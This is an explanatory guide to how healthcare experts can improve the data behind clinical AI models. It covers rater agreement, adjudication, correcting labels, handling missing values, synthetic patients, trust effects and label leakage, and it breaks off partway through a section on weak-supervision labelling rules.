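The observed agreement is 80%. Each doctor says yes to 30% of patients, so by chance they would both say yes to 9% (0.3 × 0.3) and both say no to 49% (0.7 × 0.7). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52.

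Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, while Fleiss' kappa covers larger groups. Researchers often translate the number into words, but a kappa of 0.52 counts as "weak" on one common scale and "moderate" on another, so a team should report the number itself.

A single agreement figure can hide disagreement about rare findings. *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* reports overall agreement of 0.87, which the researchers call almost perfect, but agreement was 0.97 on negative findings and only 0.25 on positive ones. For example, two doctors might both see a fracture in 1 of 100 patients, both see none in 93, and disagree on 6. They would agree on 94% of patients, but on only one of the seven in whom either doctor saw a fracture. Their Cohen's kappa would be only 0.22. If the model is meant to find fractures, the team should look at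 agreement on the positive cases first.

High agreement doesn't prove that a label is right. When Fytas and colleagues' radiologists labelled reports for consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lung's air spaces), they agreed with a kappa of 0.94, but the report labels matched the image labels with a kappa of only about 0.22. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly on what the reports described, but this often differed from what they saw on the images.

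### Settling disputes and recording doubt

A team can settle disputes by majority vote, discussion or adjudication, in which a senior expert decides. Before choosing a method, the team should sort the disputes by cause. If the instructions were unclear, it should rewrite them and have the experts relabel the affected cases. If a labeller missed something, showing them the evidence may be enough. The choice of method matters for the remaining disputes, which are differences in clinical judgment.

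*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) describes a workable form of adjudication. Two annotators independently answered questions about each patient and could abstain. If their answers differed, or if only one of them answered, a senior haematologist decided using the same records and cut-off date. The researchers excluded questions that neither annotator could answer, as well as those the haematologist could not answer. They also recorded whether each disagreement would have changed a clinical decision, which can help a team decide which disagreements to discuss further.

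A fixed rule costs less than a senior expert, but the choice of rule has a large effect on the labels. In the Cambridge study, a senior radiologist settled disputes over the images, and Fytas and colleagues tested which rules would have given the same answers. For atelectasis, counting a finding as present if either radiologist saw it matched the senior radiologist's labels with a kappa of about 0.90, while requiring both to see it gave only 0.21. The senior radiologist had evidently sided with whoever saw something. Another adjudicator might be stricter, so a team should check a rule against its own adjudicated cases before relying on it.

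Adjudicators disagree with each other too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical experts reviewed passages from chatbot answers that might contain factual errors. Two experts reviewed 114 of these passages and agreed on 92 (81%). In nearly all of those 92, both experts said there was an error, so Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.05.

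The study also shows why adjudicators should review undisputed cases as well as disputed ones. The first labellers often missed errors that the experts later confirmed. A language model helped to find these errors by flagging 389 passages that the labellers had not disputed, though it missed some errors that people had caught. A hospital without such a tool can give the adjudicator a random sample of undisputed cases to review.

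Language models can also adjudicate disagreements, but they don't always choose the most common rating. In *AcuityBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 received physicians' conflicting ratings of how urgently patients needed care. In 165 cases one rating was more common than any other, and the model chose a different one in 77 of them (46.7%). This doesn't show which rating was right. A team that uses a model this way should have a clinician review the cases in which it overrules most of the physicians.

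The team should keep every original label, whatever method it uses to settle disagreements. In *Evaluating Encoder and Decoder Models for Extended Clinical Concept Recognition*, pairs of nurses discussed their differences until they fully agreed, but the researchers did not keep the first versions, so they could not calculate how much the nurses had agreed at the start. A useful record contains each expert's label and confidence, the version of the instructions, the final label and the reason for it.

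"Uncertain" should be a label of its own. If the team forces a yes or no, the model will be trained on guesses as if they were facts. Removing the uncertain cases can make a model look more accurate than it will be in use, because the remaining cases are easier. On physicians' notes, Nagoor and colleagues' models were 82% accurate when all five labellers had agreed, but 76% accurate when at least four had. Accuracy would probably be lower still on the 190 notes with less agreement, and a hospital's software will have to process notes like these too.

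### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) examined how disagreements between experts affected models' predictions. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each case was an hourly snapshot of six variables: adrenaline, noradrenaline, inspired oxygen, blood oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. The consultants' agreement on these cases, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.383.

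The researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's labels. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, half from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the hour before a patient died. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed less on patients about to be discharged (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than on those about to die (0.267). The patients, variables and algorithm were the same for every model, so their disagreements came from the consultants' labels.

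The usual way to settle disagreements between experts is a majority vote. The researchers compared a vote among all 11 consultants with a vote among only those whose labels were "learnable". They measured learnability by training a model on part of a consultant's labels and checking how well it predicted the rest. Scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, and the restricted vote included only consultants who scored above 0.7. On the Bern patients, the model trained on the full vote scored 0.254, while the one trained on the restricted vote scored 0.438.

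Neither model was fit for use. The score was a micro-averaged F1, which in this test equals the share of patients classified correctly. A program that answered "A" for everyone would have scored 0.5. The models did worse because they often answered B, C or D, which the test always counted as wrong. The consultants had rated how ill patients were, but the models were tested on predicting who would leave or die within the hour. The restricted vote may have scored higher partly because its labels included more A's and E's. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and more lenient cut-offs, the restricted vote was only slightly better than the full vote.

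Learnability is also an imperfect measure of quality. A consultant who looks only at the noradrenaline dose would be easy for a model to imitate, while one who weighs all six variables together might look inconsistent because 60 cases are too few for the model to learn the pattern. A low score is therefore a good reason to talk to the consultant before deciding whether to discard their labels. Sylolypavan and colleagues plan to check consistency more directly by slipping some cases in twice and seeing whether the expert gives the same answer.

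The study also casts doubt on the idea of a "super expert" whose labels should overrule everyone else's, but its evidence about seniority is weak. The data were anonymous, so the researchers did not know which consultants were senior. They could only show that consultants whose labels were easy to learn did not reliably produce the best models for Bern.

Later studies also found that experts disagree, and that how much they disagree depends on the task. Agreement (kappa) was 0.186 among the five clinicians in Nagoor and colleagues' study. Among the radiologists in Fytas and colleagues' study, it ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for fluid around the lungs. Neither study tested the restricted vote, so the evidence for its benefit still comes from 60 cases at one hospital.

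### When correcting labels stops paying

Even a large clean-up of the labels may not improve the model. In *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations*, Mouches, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained models to find epileptic spikes, short bursts of abnormal activity, in magnetic recordings of the brain. Over three rounds, experts reviewed the original labels alongside the models' detections. They rejected 1,229 of 3,323 labelled spikes (37%) and added 2,570 new ones.

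The researchers retrained their two models after each round and tested them on ten other patients, whose recordings a neurologist had labelled from scratch. The models' performance barely changed, although both became slightly more sensitive. The better one ended with an F1 of 0.46, where 1 would mean it found every spike without false alarms.

However, when the researchers flipped labels at random, performance fell sharply once the errors exceeded about 10% of the number of spikes. The original errors did less damage, probably because the wrongly labelled events looked much like real spikes. The researchers also suspect that the corrections had little weight in training because spikes were so rare in the recordings.

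In another project, correcting the labels made a model much more accurate. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions in which a language model must calculate medical scores from patient notes. An earlier language model had helped to produce the answers, and at least 27% of the test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate from the notes. A model trained on recalculated answers scored 13.5 percentage points higher on cases labelled by physicians than one trained on the original answers.

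The type of error may explain the difference. A misread note or a faulty formula can produce the same mistake repeatedly, and a model will learn it as a rule, whereas scattered mistakes on borderline cases contain no consistent pattern to learn. A team should therefore look first for errors that repeat, such as a clinic that always uses the wrong code or a group of patients whom doctors underdiagnose.

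Ye and colleagues also show how to use physicians' time well. Software recalculated every test answer five times without seeing the original and kept a result only if at least four runs agreed. Three physicians then worked through 50 of the cases with the largest differences between the new and original answers, mostly without seeing either one. The new answers matched the physicians' in 74% of these cases, compared with 20% for the originals. Because the team chose the cases with the largest differences, the 20% is not a reliable estimate for the benchmark as a whole. The software still needed checking, since its answers did not match the physicians' in 26% of these cases.

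*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews what experts gain from correcting the outlines a model draws on images. It distinguishes between improving the outline on the current image and teaching the model something it can use on later images.

Few studies compare correcting a model's labels with other uses of the same time. In one that did, two annotators spent equal time either correcting a model's outlines or labelling images densely from scratch. Measurements from the models trained on corrections matched the reference slightly better (an R² of 0.80 against 0.75), but the difference was not significant. Other results look more impressive but leave out some of the work. One physician outlined 933 hearts with a model's help, retraining it along the way. The last ten took 122 seconds each, compared with 421 seconds by hand, but this excludes the work on the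 earlier hearts that made the model useful.

Corrections can also become slower as the model improves. Sporring describes a study in which later rounds took annotators longer, probably because the remaining errors were smaller and harder to find. Relabelling can also introduce new errors (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025), and experts who see the model's answer while they work may copy its mistakes.

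These results suggest correcting the test labels first, even if the training labels stay noisy. Mouches and colleagues still consider clean labels essential for testing. In MedCalc-Bench, faulty answers made leading language models look 16 to 23 percentage points less accurate than they were. Once the test labels are corrected, the team can correct the training labels in batches of perhaps 200. A data scientist retrains the model several times with and without each batch of corrections and compares the results on separate, carefully labelled cases, leaving the final test set untouched. If the gain is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, the experts' time is probably better spent on new patients.

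### One expert's preferences or a group's standard

A model trained on one expert's labels will reproduce that expert's rating habits. Two of the Glasgow consultants had labels that were easy to learn, but one had rated 10% of the training cases as E and the other 1.7%. On the same Bern records, the model trained on the first consultant's labels rated 11.2% of patients as E, and the model trained on the second's rated 1.5%, or roughly 290 patients against 40. If an E triggered an urgent review, the choice of consultant would change the number of urgent reviews about sevenfold.

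An annotator's errors matter less when they are random than when they are consistent. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* describes a model trained on one annotator's labels to find multiple sclerosis lesions. Its median F1 was higher against a consensus of experts (0.667) than against that annotator's own labels (0.615), perhaps because the model averaged out some of the annotator's random mistakes. It could not have averaged out a consistent habit, such as always ignoring very small lesions.

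A group standard can lose information as well. *ProSona* (2025) shows a lung nodule outlined by several experts, where the majority vote cut off faint extensions at the edge that could be part of the tumour and matter for planning treatment. ProSona keeps the experts' different styles so users can see several plausible outlines. *DiffOSeg* (2025) first learns the group's consensus and then adapts to one expert's preferences.

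Adapting a model to one expert makes most sense when that expert checks every result. A radiotherapist who prefers wide margins can have a model that draws them, because she reviews each outline before treatment. A sepsis alert that goes to every ward needs a threshold that the departments have agreed on, because the nurse who receives it cannot tell whose judgment it reflects.

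## Removing, correcting and adding patient records

Even with perfect labels, a model can learn the wrong things if other values in the records are false or if some kinds of patients are missing. Healthcare experts can correct values, drop variables, exclude patients and add new ones. In two studies with diabetes models, most participants raised the model's accuracy this way within half an hour. But each of these changes can also do damage that accuracy doesn't show.

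### Impossible values

Suppose five women have recorded BMIs of 28, 32, 34, 36 and 0, the last a false zero like those in the Pima records. The zero lowers the average from 32.5 to 26, and a learning algorithm will treat the fifth woman as the thinnest. If she has diabetes, the model may learn that extreme thinness raises the risk of diabetes.

The first step is to mark the zero as missing. A data scientist then has to decide what the algorithm gets in its place, and each option has a cost:

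- Deleting the patient is simple, but 374 of the 768 women have no insulin value. Deleting them all would cost almost half the data, including hundreds of good glucose measurements.
- Filling in the average keeps these women in the data, but it gives all 374 the same invented insulin value, whether or not they have diabetes.
- Leaving the value blank invents nothing, but some algorithms can't handle blanks, and others may learn from the blank itself. If doctors order an insulin test only when they suspect a problem, a missing test predicts good health until that habit changes.

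Healthcare experts can help by explaining why a value is missing. A nurse may know whether weights are missing for a reason unrelated to the patients' health, such as the ward's scales being broken for a month, or because staff didn't weigh patients who were too ill to stand.

The clinic's software also has to record missing values the same way as the training data. In the example of the ten invented patients, the model classified a patient as diabetic at a glucose of 127 or more. If the clinic's software recorded a missing glucose test as zero, the model would classify every untested patient as not diabetic.

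### Limits on a variable

In the software that Bhattacharya and colleagues built, setting a limit on a variable removes the whole record of any patient whose value falls outside it, not just the value. Moving the lower limit for insulin just above zero would therefore remove all 374 women without an insulin value. Limits work best for values that are clearly wrong and rare.

Setting a limit at the edge of the normal range can remove the patients the model is meant to detect. For example, an upper limit of 140 mg/dl on two-hour glucose, the usual boundary of normal, would remove many of the diabetic women.

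Before applying a limit, the expert should check how many patients it would remove and how many of them have the disease. If a limit on BMI removes 20 women and 15 of them are diabetic, it is probably removing real illness from the data. The distribution charts in the EXMOS software don't show what else the removed patients have in common.

### Dropping variables and excluding patients

Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of an expert who considers diastolic blood pressure unimportant for diabetes and switches it off. This may be a mistake even if the expert is right about the biology. High blood pressure and diabetes often occur together, so blood pressure can help predict diabetes without causing it. It makes more sense to drop a variable that may not be available when the model has to make its prediction, or one that may reflect what staff already suspect, like the priest's visits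 in intensive care.

Dropping a variable can also keep patients in the dataset. Dropping the insulin column keeps all 768 women but discards 394 real insulin measurements.

But dropping a variable doesn't always remove its influence. If an expert drops age because the model relies on it too much, the number of pregnancies still gives the model some of the same information, since older women have had more time to have children. The team should keep the dropped column in its records, because it needs patients' ages to check whether the model works equally well for younger and older patients.

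The EXMOS paper also mentions excluding patients over 80. In the Pima file, this would remove only one woman, aged 81, so the model already had almost no basis for predictions about such patients. The same exclusion could remove hundreds of patients from a hospital's own records.

The EXMOS model would still return a prediction for an 85-year-old. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree splits patients at cut-offs such as "age 60 or more", so it would treat her like the oldest patients left in the training data. Unless the developers add a warning, her doctor will not know that the model does this. Anyone who excludes a group from training should therefore ensure that the software gives no predictions for that group, or at least warns the user.

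### Balancing the classes

To balance the 500 non-diabetic women in the Pima records with the 268 diabetic ones, automated steering can generate synthetic patients. One common method, SMOTE, picks a real diabetic patient and another diabetic patient with similar values, and places a new patient somewhere between them:

new patient = first patient + u × (second patient − first patient), where u is a random number between 0 and 1

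In the invented table, patient F has a glucose of 133 and a BMI of 33, and patient G has a glucose of 147 and a BMI of 30. If u is 0.5, the new patient has a glucose of 140 and a BMI of 31.5. The software labels her diabetic, although no doctor has examined her.

Balancing the whole Pima file would take 232 synthetic women with diabetes. Diabetic patients would then make up half of the data instead of 35%, so a model that reports risks would overstate them. If the synthetic women resemble the real ones, balancing multiplies every patient's predicted odds of diabetes by 500/268, or about 1.87. For a woman with a real risk of 30%, the odds would rise from 0.43 to 0.80, and the model would report a risk of 44%.

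A model trained on balanced data usually finds more of the diabetic women but raises more false alarms. Lowering the cut-off has much the same effect without adding invented patients. An expert who sees the suggestion "correct class imbalance" should therefore ask what the team wants to achieve. If the goal is to miss fewer cases, the team should try lowering the cut-off first.

### Manual and automated steering compared

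Bhattacharya and colleagues ran the fair comparison that the EXMOS study lacked. They recruited 74 healthcare experts through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and randomly assigned 37 to each method. The participants were doctors, nurses, paramedics and other health workers, some still in training. All had experience of caring for diabetic patients, and 60 were under 30.

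Both groups saw the same dashboard and worked on a model trained on the Pima records. The manual group could switch variables on or off and set limits. The automated group saw a list of problems in the data, an estimate of each problem's impact, and charts of the data before and after correction. They then chose which corrections to apply. Everyone had 10 minutes to raise the model's accuracy and could retrain it repeatedly.

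In the manual group, 84% of participants (31 people) improved the model's accuracy, compared with 67% (about 25 people) in the automated group. That gap alone could be due to chance, but the researchers' main test compared all participants' final accuracy and found a clear difference. The result implies that a randomly chosen member of the manual group would reach higher accuracy than a randomly chosen member of the automated group about 77% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

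| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Higher with manual steering | < 0.001 |
| Share of attempts that raised accuracy | 0.71 manual, 0.51 automated | 0.005 |
| Mouse clicks | More with manual steering | < 0.001 |
| Mouse hover time | No significant difference | 0.41 |
| Number of retraining attempts | No significant difference | 0.30 |
| Change in trust | No significant difference | 0.90 |
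| Change in tested understanding of the system | No significant difference | 0.68 |

The manual group scored significantly higher on the test of understanding after the task than before it, while the automated group's improvement was not significant. But the two groups' improvements did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that manual steering teaches people more.

The results favour manual steering, but only for accuracy, the participants' goal. This goal may have disadvantaged the automated group. Correcting a class imbalance can help a model find more diabetic women while lowering its overall accuracy, and that would have counted as a failure in the study. The manual controls also allow far more combinations than a short list of corrections, so manual users had more chances to find a version that happened to suit this test set.

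The study had no comparison group of data scientists or people without clinical training, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from clinical knowledge. In an earlier description of the software, Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote that more experienced participants were more confident and effective with manual steering, but the 2025 paper gives no figures on this.

Some participants in the manual group were afraid of damaging the data. One wrote, "There is too much risk involved when dealing with medical data directly." Others became sceptical when their changes made the model worse.

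Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that experts with direct control may introduce bias or cause overfitting, which means the model fits the data at hand closely but does worse on new patients. They also mention deliberate manipulation. They want AI specialists to check the changes, and they want thorough tests on representative data before any broad use. They leave open whether accuracy or data quality should come first.

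Their preferred solution, which they have not tested, is a hybrid of the two methods with peer approval and a way to undo changes. In the Pima records, a hybrid system could list the 35 women with a blood pressure of 0 and propose marking those values as missing. The expert would confirm this change, but would decline if the software also proposed marking zero pregnancies as missing.

### Whether the filters also changed the test patients

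The 2025 paper describes manual steering as a change to the training data. It does not state whether the software also applied the experts' limits to the test patients. This matters because removing difficult patients from the test set raises accuracy without improving the predictions.

Suppose a test set has 150 patients, ten of them over 80. The model is correct for 112 of the 140 younger patients and five of the ten older ones, so its accuracy is 117 out of 150, or 78%. If an age limit also removes the older patients from the test set, accuracy rises to 112 out of 140, or 80%, even though the model hasn't changed and patients over 80 will still come to the clinic.

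Some of the manual group's advantage could come from this effect, but only if the software filtered the test patients. Automated removal of outliers raises the same question.

A hospital can easily check its own software by comparing the number of test patients before and after setting a limit. If the number falls, the two accuracy figures are not comparable, and a data scientist should test both versions of the model on the original test patients. When someone drops a variable, the software has to ignore that column for the test patients too, but all of them should stay in the test set.

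### Guiding a generator of synthetic patients

Limits can only remove patient records. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025) tested software that lets healthcare experts add synthetic records. The researchers used an open dataset of 4,303 patients to build a model that predicted type 2 diabetes from 17 variables, including test results, lifestyle and family history. The model was 93% accurate before any changes.

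The software shows how well the data represent different groups of patients. Its first measure is the representation rate:

representation rate = patients in the group / patients in the largest group

In the paper's example, 500 patients have a mild form of a disease, 150 a moderate form and 250 a severe form. Their representation rates are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. The second measure is based on coverage, the minimum number of patients that each group needs. If the minimum is 200, the moderate group falls short. The paper gives no formula for the "coverage rate" it reports, but the rate presumably reflects how many groups reach the minimum, here two out of three.

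A high representation rate means the groups are similar in size, not that the data resemble the patients in a clinic. To score 1.0 on every age group, a dataset would need as many 90-year-olds as 50-year-olds. Some participants noticed this problem and wanted to choose which groups to balance, because balancing all of them is unrealistic.

The researchers recruited 35 participants through Prolific: 12 physicians, 12 nurses and 11 others, such as paramedics and medical researchers. The participants had up to 30 minutes for the following steps, and could repeat them:

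1. Look through the variables for groups with few patients, and see how accurate the model is for each group.
2. Choose the groups that need more patients, set the range of values and say how many synthetic patients to generate.
3. Check the synthetic patients, correct or delete the implausible ones, and retrain the model with the rest.

The generator, CTGAN, consists of two neural networks. One produces artificial records and the other learns to tell them apart from real ones, which pushes the first to produce more realistic records.

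Of the 35 participants, 24 raised the model's accuracy, by 2.1% on average, and the other 11 left it unchanged. Participants could see the accuracy after each retraining and discard synthetic data that didn't help, which may be why nobody finished with a less accurate model.

The researchers also ran an automated search that generated patients to maximize the two representation measures, with no expert checking the results. It reached 93.8% accuracy, and the researchers report that the participants' average was 1.3% higher. This fits the other figures only if the average leaves out the 11 people who made no progress, or if the 2.1% covers all 35. If the 2.1% applies only to the 24 who improved the model, the average for everyone was about 94.4%, roughly 0.6 percentage points above the automated search. The search was also a weak comparison, because a data scientist would normally check synthetic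 records for obvious contradictions.

The successful participants made about as many edits as the others, but over 28% more of their edits were to diagnostic measures such as glucose. The researchers infer that the generator made more errors in these values and that correcting them helped the model. If so, a hospital should ask its experts to check the test results of synthetic patients first.

Representation improved for 31 of the 35 participants, by about 4% on the representation rate and 6% on the coverage rate. Physicians achieved significantly higher representation rates than the other two groups, apparently because they paid attention to all types of variables. Nurses paid less attention to diagnostic measures, and the remaining participants paid less attention to lifestyle. But physicians were not significantly better on the coverage rate or accuracy, so the study gives no strong reason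 to reserve this work for them.

Participants with more than five years of experience with diabetic patients also did better on representation, though there were only nine of them. Participants who scored higher on a test about representation bias, the problem of having too few patients from some groups, did better too. They took this test after the task, so they may have learned the concept by doing the task well.

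### When the synthetic data are poor

When participants asked for more synthetic patients than there were real ones to learn from, the existing model's accuracy on the new records fell, and the records contained more outliers and abnormal values. The software warned about this but did not prevent it, and some participants generated more than 50,000 synthetic patients. Checking 50,000 records at two seconds each would take almost 28 hours, but the participants had 30 minutes.

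The researchers recommend a strict upper limit on synthetic patients. A hospital could start with no more synthetic patients than real ones in any group, and no more than its experts have time to review. The software displays the existing model's confidence to help experts find faulty records, but this is not a good substitute for reading them. A model that has seen few patients from a group may also be wrong about which members of that group are plausible.

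The overall data-quality score fell significantly after the participants' work, although the records contained fewer outliers. The main reason was that the variables had become more strongly correlated, which counts as a fault in the score. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the data may have become more realistic, because BMI and blood pressure, for example, tend to rise together in real patients.

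This is possible, but there is another explanation. One participant changed synthetic patients who had a very low BMI and very high blood pressure, reasoning that thin people usually have low blood pressure. But some thin people have severe hypertension, for instance because of kidney disease. If experts change every unusual patient to look typical, the data will contain too few unusual patients, and the model may fail on real patients like them. The study did not compare the edited records with new real patients, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

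Experts should therefore distinguish impossible records from rare ones. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) gives the example of a synthetic patient with a high obesity level and a BMI below 18. An expert can safely delete this record because no such patient can exist. A thin patient with high blood pressure is rare but possible, so that record should stay unless such patients are far more common in the data than in real life.

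### Why synthetic patients cannot replace missing ones

Hospitals use synthetic patients because collecting real data is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. But a generator can only learn from the patients in its training data, so one trained on the Pima women cannot show how diabetes differs in men. If a small group is in the data but unusual in some way, the generator will copy that too. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that uncontrolled generation can preserve the original bias, because these methods aim to keep the statistical properties of the data.

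Suppose a dataset has five patients over 80, and three of them have diabetes. With so few patients, the true share of diabetics in this age group could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A generator then produces 500 similar patients, 300 of them diabetic. If these were real people, the share would lie between about 56% and 64%. The estimate now looks precise, but nobody has examined any more real patients, so the true share is as uncertain as before.

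An expert who sets limits or edits records adds something that wasn't in the data, such as her knowledge of which blood pressures are typical of patients over 80 with diabetes. But the model will learn her opinion, including any mistakes in it, as if it were an observation. The team should mark every synthetic or edited record so that others can find and remove it later.

Synthetic patients are most useful when a group is small but the real patients in it are already varied. They can then keep the algorithm from giving the group too little weight. If the data include only a handful of patients from the group, or none, the hospital has to collect more data or avoid using the model for those patients.

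In either case, the test set should never include synthetic patients. The debiasing paper also requires this and recommends a final evaluation on separate, untouched data. A test set with only five real patients over 80 can't show that the model works for this group, however many synthetic ones the training data included.

### Whether steering changes trust more than it changes the model

Clinicians might trust a model more simply because they have worked on it. That would be dangerous if their work had not improved the model. Studies so far give mixed results.

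In the comparison of manual and automated steering, both groups trusted the system slightly more after the task, but neither increase was significant. Participants who achieved higher accuracy did not trust the system significantly more than others. It is reassuring that control over the data didn't make people overconfident, but their trust also didn't reflect how well the model performed.

In the debiasing study, trust rose by about 7% on average, and the increase was significant. There was no control group, so the tutorial videos or getting used to the software could have caused some of it. Trust rose clearly among the nine most experienced participants, but among the 15 least experienced it fell on average, judging by the sign of the paper's test statistic, although this fall could be due to chance.

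In that study, trust was higher among participants who achieved better representation rates, which the software displayed on screen. Participants in the 2025 steering study also said that a rising data-quality score made them more confident. People may be responding to the scores as much as to the model, so a score that rises after every change could build trust in a model that is getting worse.

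*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, July 2026) separated the two by keeping the system fixed. In three experiments, people gave feedback to a system that never learned from it and whose accuracy stayed at 80%. The participants were crowd workers and computer science students rather than clinicians.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a system had found the faces in a series of photos. Some only marked each answer as right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. The researchers told about half of the participants that the system would update after each round. These people tended to agree slightly that the system used their feedback correctly, although it had not used any of the feedback.

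Telling people about updates made no significant difference to their trust in the system or their estimates of its accuracy. But people in all groups thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who corrected the boxes also viewed the system's changes more negatively, though this result was only just significant.

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. This experiment's tests don't support that, because neither difference was significant, although the difference in estimated accuracy came close. The claim rests on the team's 2020 study, and the new experiment reuses part of that study's data.

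The other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. It showed the five words that contributed most to each answer, and some participants could replace these words with their own. This time, people thought the system became more accurate from the first round to the last. Giving feedback had no significant effect, and even those who gave none thought the system had improved when it had not.

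Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the kind of task explains the difference. A missed face is an obvious error, and correcting one after another draws attention to the system's faults. Which words matter most is partly a matter of opinion, so people may come to accept the system's choices. But the experiments also differed in other ways, including the explanations on the screen, and the researchers did not test the effect of subjectivity separately. If this explanation is right, clinicians may underrate a model after correcting obvious labelling errors and overrate it after debating which variables matter.

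A clinician's impression that a model has improved is weak evidence that it has. A hospital could instead show clinicians predictions from the old and new versions for the same past patients, without saying which version made each prediction, and compare their preferences with the confirmed diagnoses. If clinicians prefer the new version only when they know it contains their own changes, their approval should not be treated as evidence that it is better.

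## Building a model with a data scientist or with code-free tools

Healthcare experts who correct labels and records still leave many decisions to whoever builds the model, such as what it should predict and which variables it may use. They can influence these decisions by working with a data scientist, who turns their knowledge into variables and rules. They can also build the model themselves, on a code-free platform or with a coding agent. The main danger either way is leakage, where a model is trained or tested on information it won't have in the clinic and so looks better than it is.

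### Physicians' knowledge as variables

Delirium, a sudden state of confusion, is common among older hospital patients, and staff often miss it. *Can Physician Expertise Improve Machine Learning Identification of Delirium?* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians could help data scientists build a better model to detect it, using data from 3,862 admissions to six Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2015. About a quarter of the patients had delirium.

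The physicians named signs they considered important, and the data scientists calculated them for each admission. These included the number of room transfers, abnormal sodium levels and orders for antipsychotics, which doctors sometimes give to agitated patients. The physicians also objected to how the team judged an early model. It was no more accurate (74%) than a program that never predicted delirium, and it found only 51% of delirium cases. They asked for higher sensitivity instead.

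The team compared this model with an automated version, in which software chose the variables without physicians. It trained both on the earlier admissions and tested them on the last six months. The main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged patients who really have the condition:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

F1 is high only if both are high. The last two rows of this table follow from the paper's percentages.

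| | With physicians | Without physicians |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.719 | 0.652 |
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 65.4% |
| Precision | 70.8% | 64.9% |
| Delirium cases found | 97 of 133 | 87 of 133 |
| False alarms | 40 | 47 |

The physicians' version found ten more patients with delirium and raised seven fewer false alarms. The paper gives no significance test for this difference.

The paper gives the size of the test set as 104, but that can't be right for these figures, because no whole number of correct predictions out of 104 gives the 85.1% accuracy of the physicians' version. The figures do fit 509 admissions, which is also the number left from the 3,862 after removing the 3,353 used for training. Elsewhere, the paper reports an F1 of only 0.646 for what looks like the same model and test. That F1 does fit 104 patients, so the two results probably come from different groups, but the paper doesn't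 explain the difference.

The results over time are also less favourable to the physicians. When Qin and colleagues tested the models on different six-month periods, the automated version had a higher average F1 (0.749 against 0.701) but was much less stable (standard deviation 0.136 against 0.024). They conclude that the physicians' version did better in every period, but its best F1 was 0.719, so the automated version must have scored higher in at least one period. The results suggest that physicians made the model steadier, but not that they made it more accurate overall.

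### Variables that give away the answer

One of the delirium model's strongest predictors was F05, the diagnosis code for delirium. Another was the number of antipsychotic orders, which doctors often place after they have noticed the confusion. In one version, the strongest predictor was a score derived from radiology reports, which may well mention delirium as the reason for a confused patient's brain scan.

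Whether this is a fault depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants to count last year's delirium cases can use everything in the records, including the code. The labels came from a separate chart review, so the code was evidence of delirium but didn't determine the label. But a ward that wants a warning before anyone has noticed the delirium can't use information that staff record afterwards. Qin and colleagues accept that their model is better for detecting delirium than for giving early warning.

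Diagnosis codes often cause this problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* explains that hospitals assign them mainly for billing, usually after discharge and without recording when the doctor made the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 92 published models that predicted an outcome of a hospital stay, such as whether the patient would die. All of them used a public database whose documentation warns against using a stay's codes to predict its outcome, but 37 of the models (40%) did so anyway.

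To show the effect, the researchers trained models to predict deaths in hospital from diagnosis codes alone, without vital signs or blood tests. The AUC was about 0.97, higher than that of published models that used far more information. The most predictive codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care", but a prediction of death doesn't help a doctor once brain death has been recorded.

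Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction first and then checking whether each variable is available by then. The check should use the time when the record system stored the value, because other timestamps can be misleading. For instance, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add that mark later. For a delirium alert 24 hours after admission, the check might look like this:

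| Variable | When the hospital has it | Use in the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Age | At admission | Yes |
| Dementia diagnosis from an earlier stay | Before admission | Yes |
| First sodium result | Usually within hours | Yes, if stored by 24 hours |
| Antipsychotic orders | Throughout the stay | Only orders from the first 24 hours |
| Delirium code for this stay | Usually after discharge | No |
| Length of stay | At discharge | No |

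A data scientist can look up the storage times, but a clinician has to judge whether a variable that passes the check, such as an early antipsychotic order, only reflects what staff already suspect.

### Labelling rules written as code

Healthcare experts can also give a data scientist rules for labelling records, a method called weak supervision. Each rule assigns a label to a record or gives none, and software combines the labels from all the rules.

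Suppose a geriatrician suggests three rules for delirium:

1. If a nurse's note contains "confused" or "disoriented", vote "delirium".
2. If a bedside screening test for delirium was negative, vote "not delirium".
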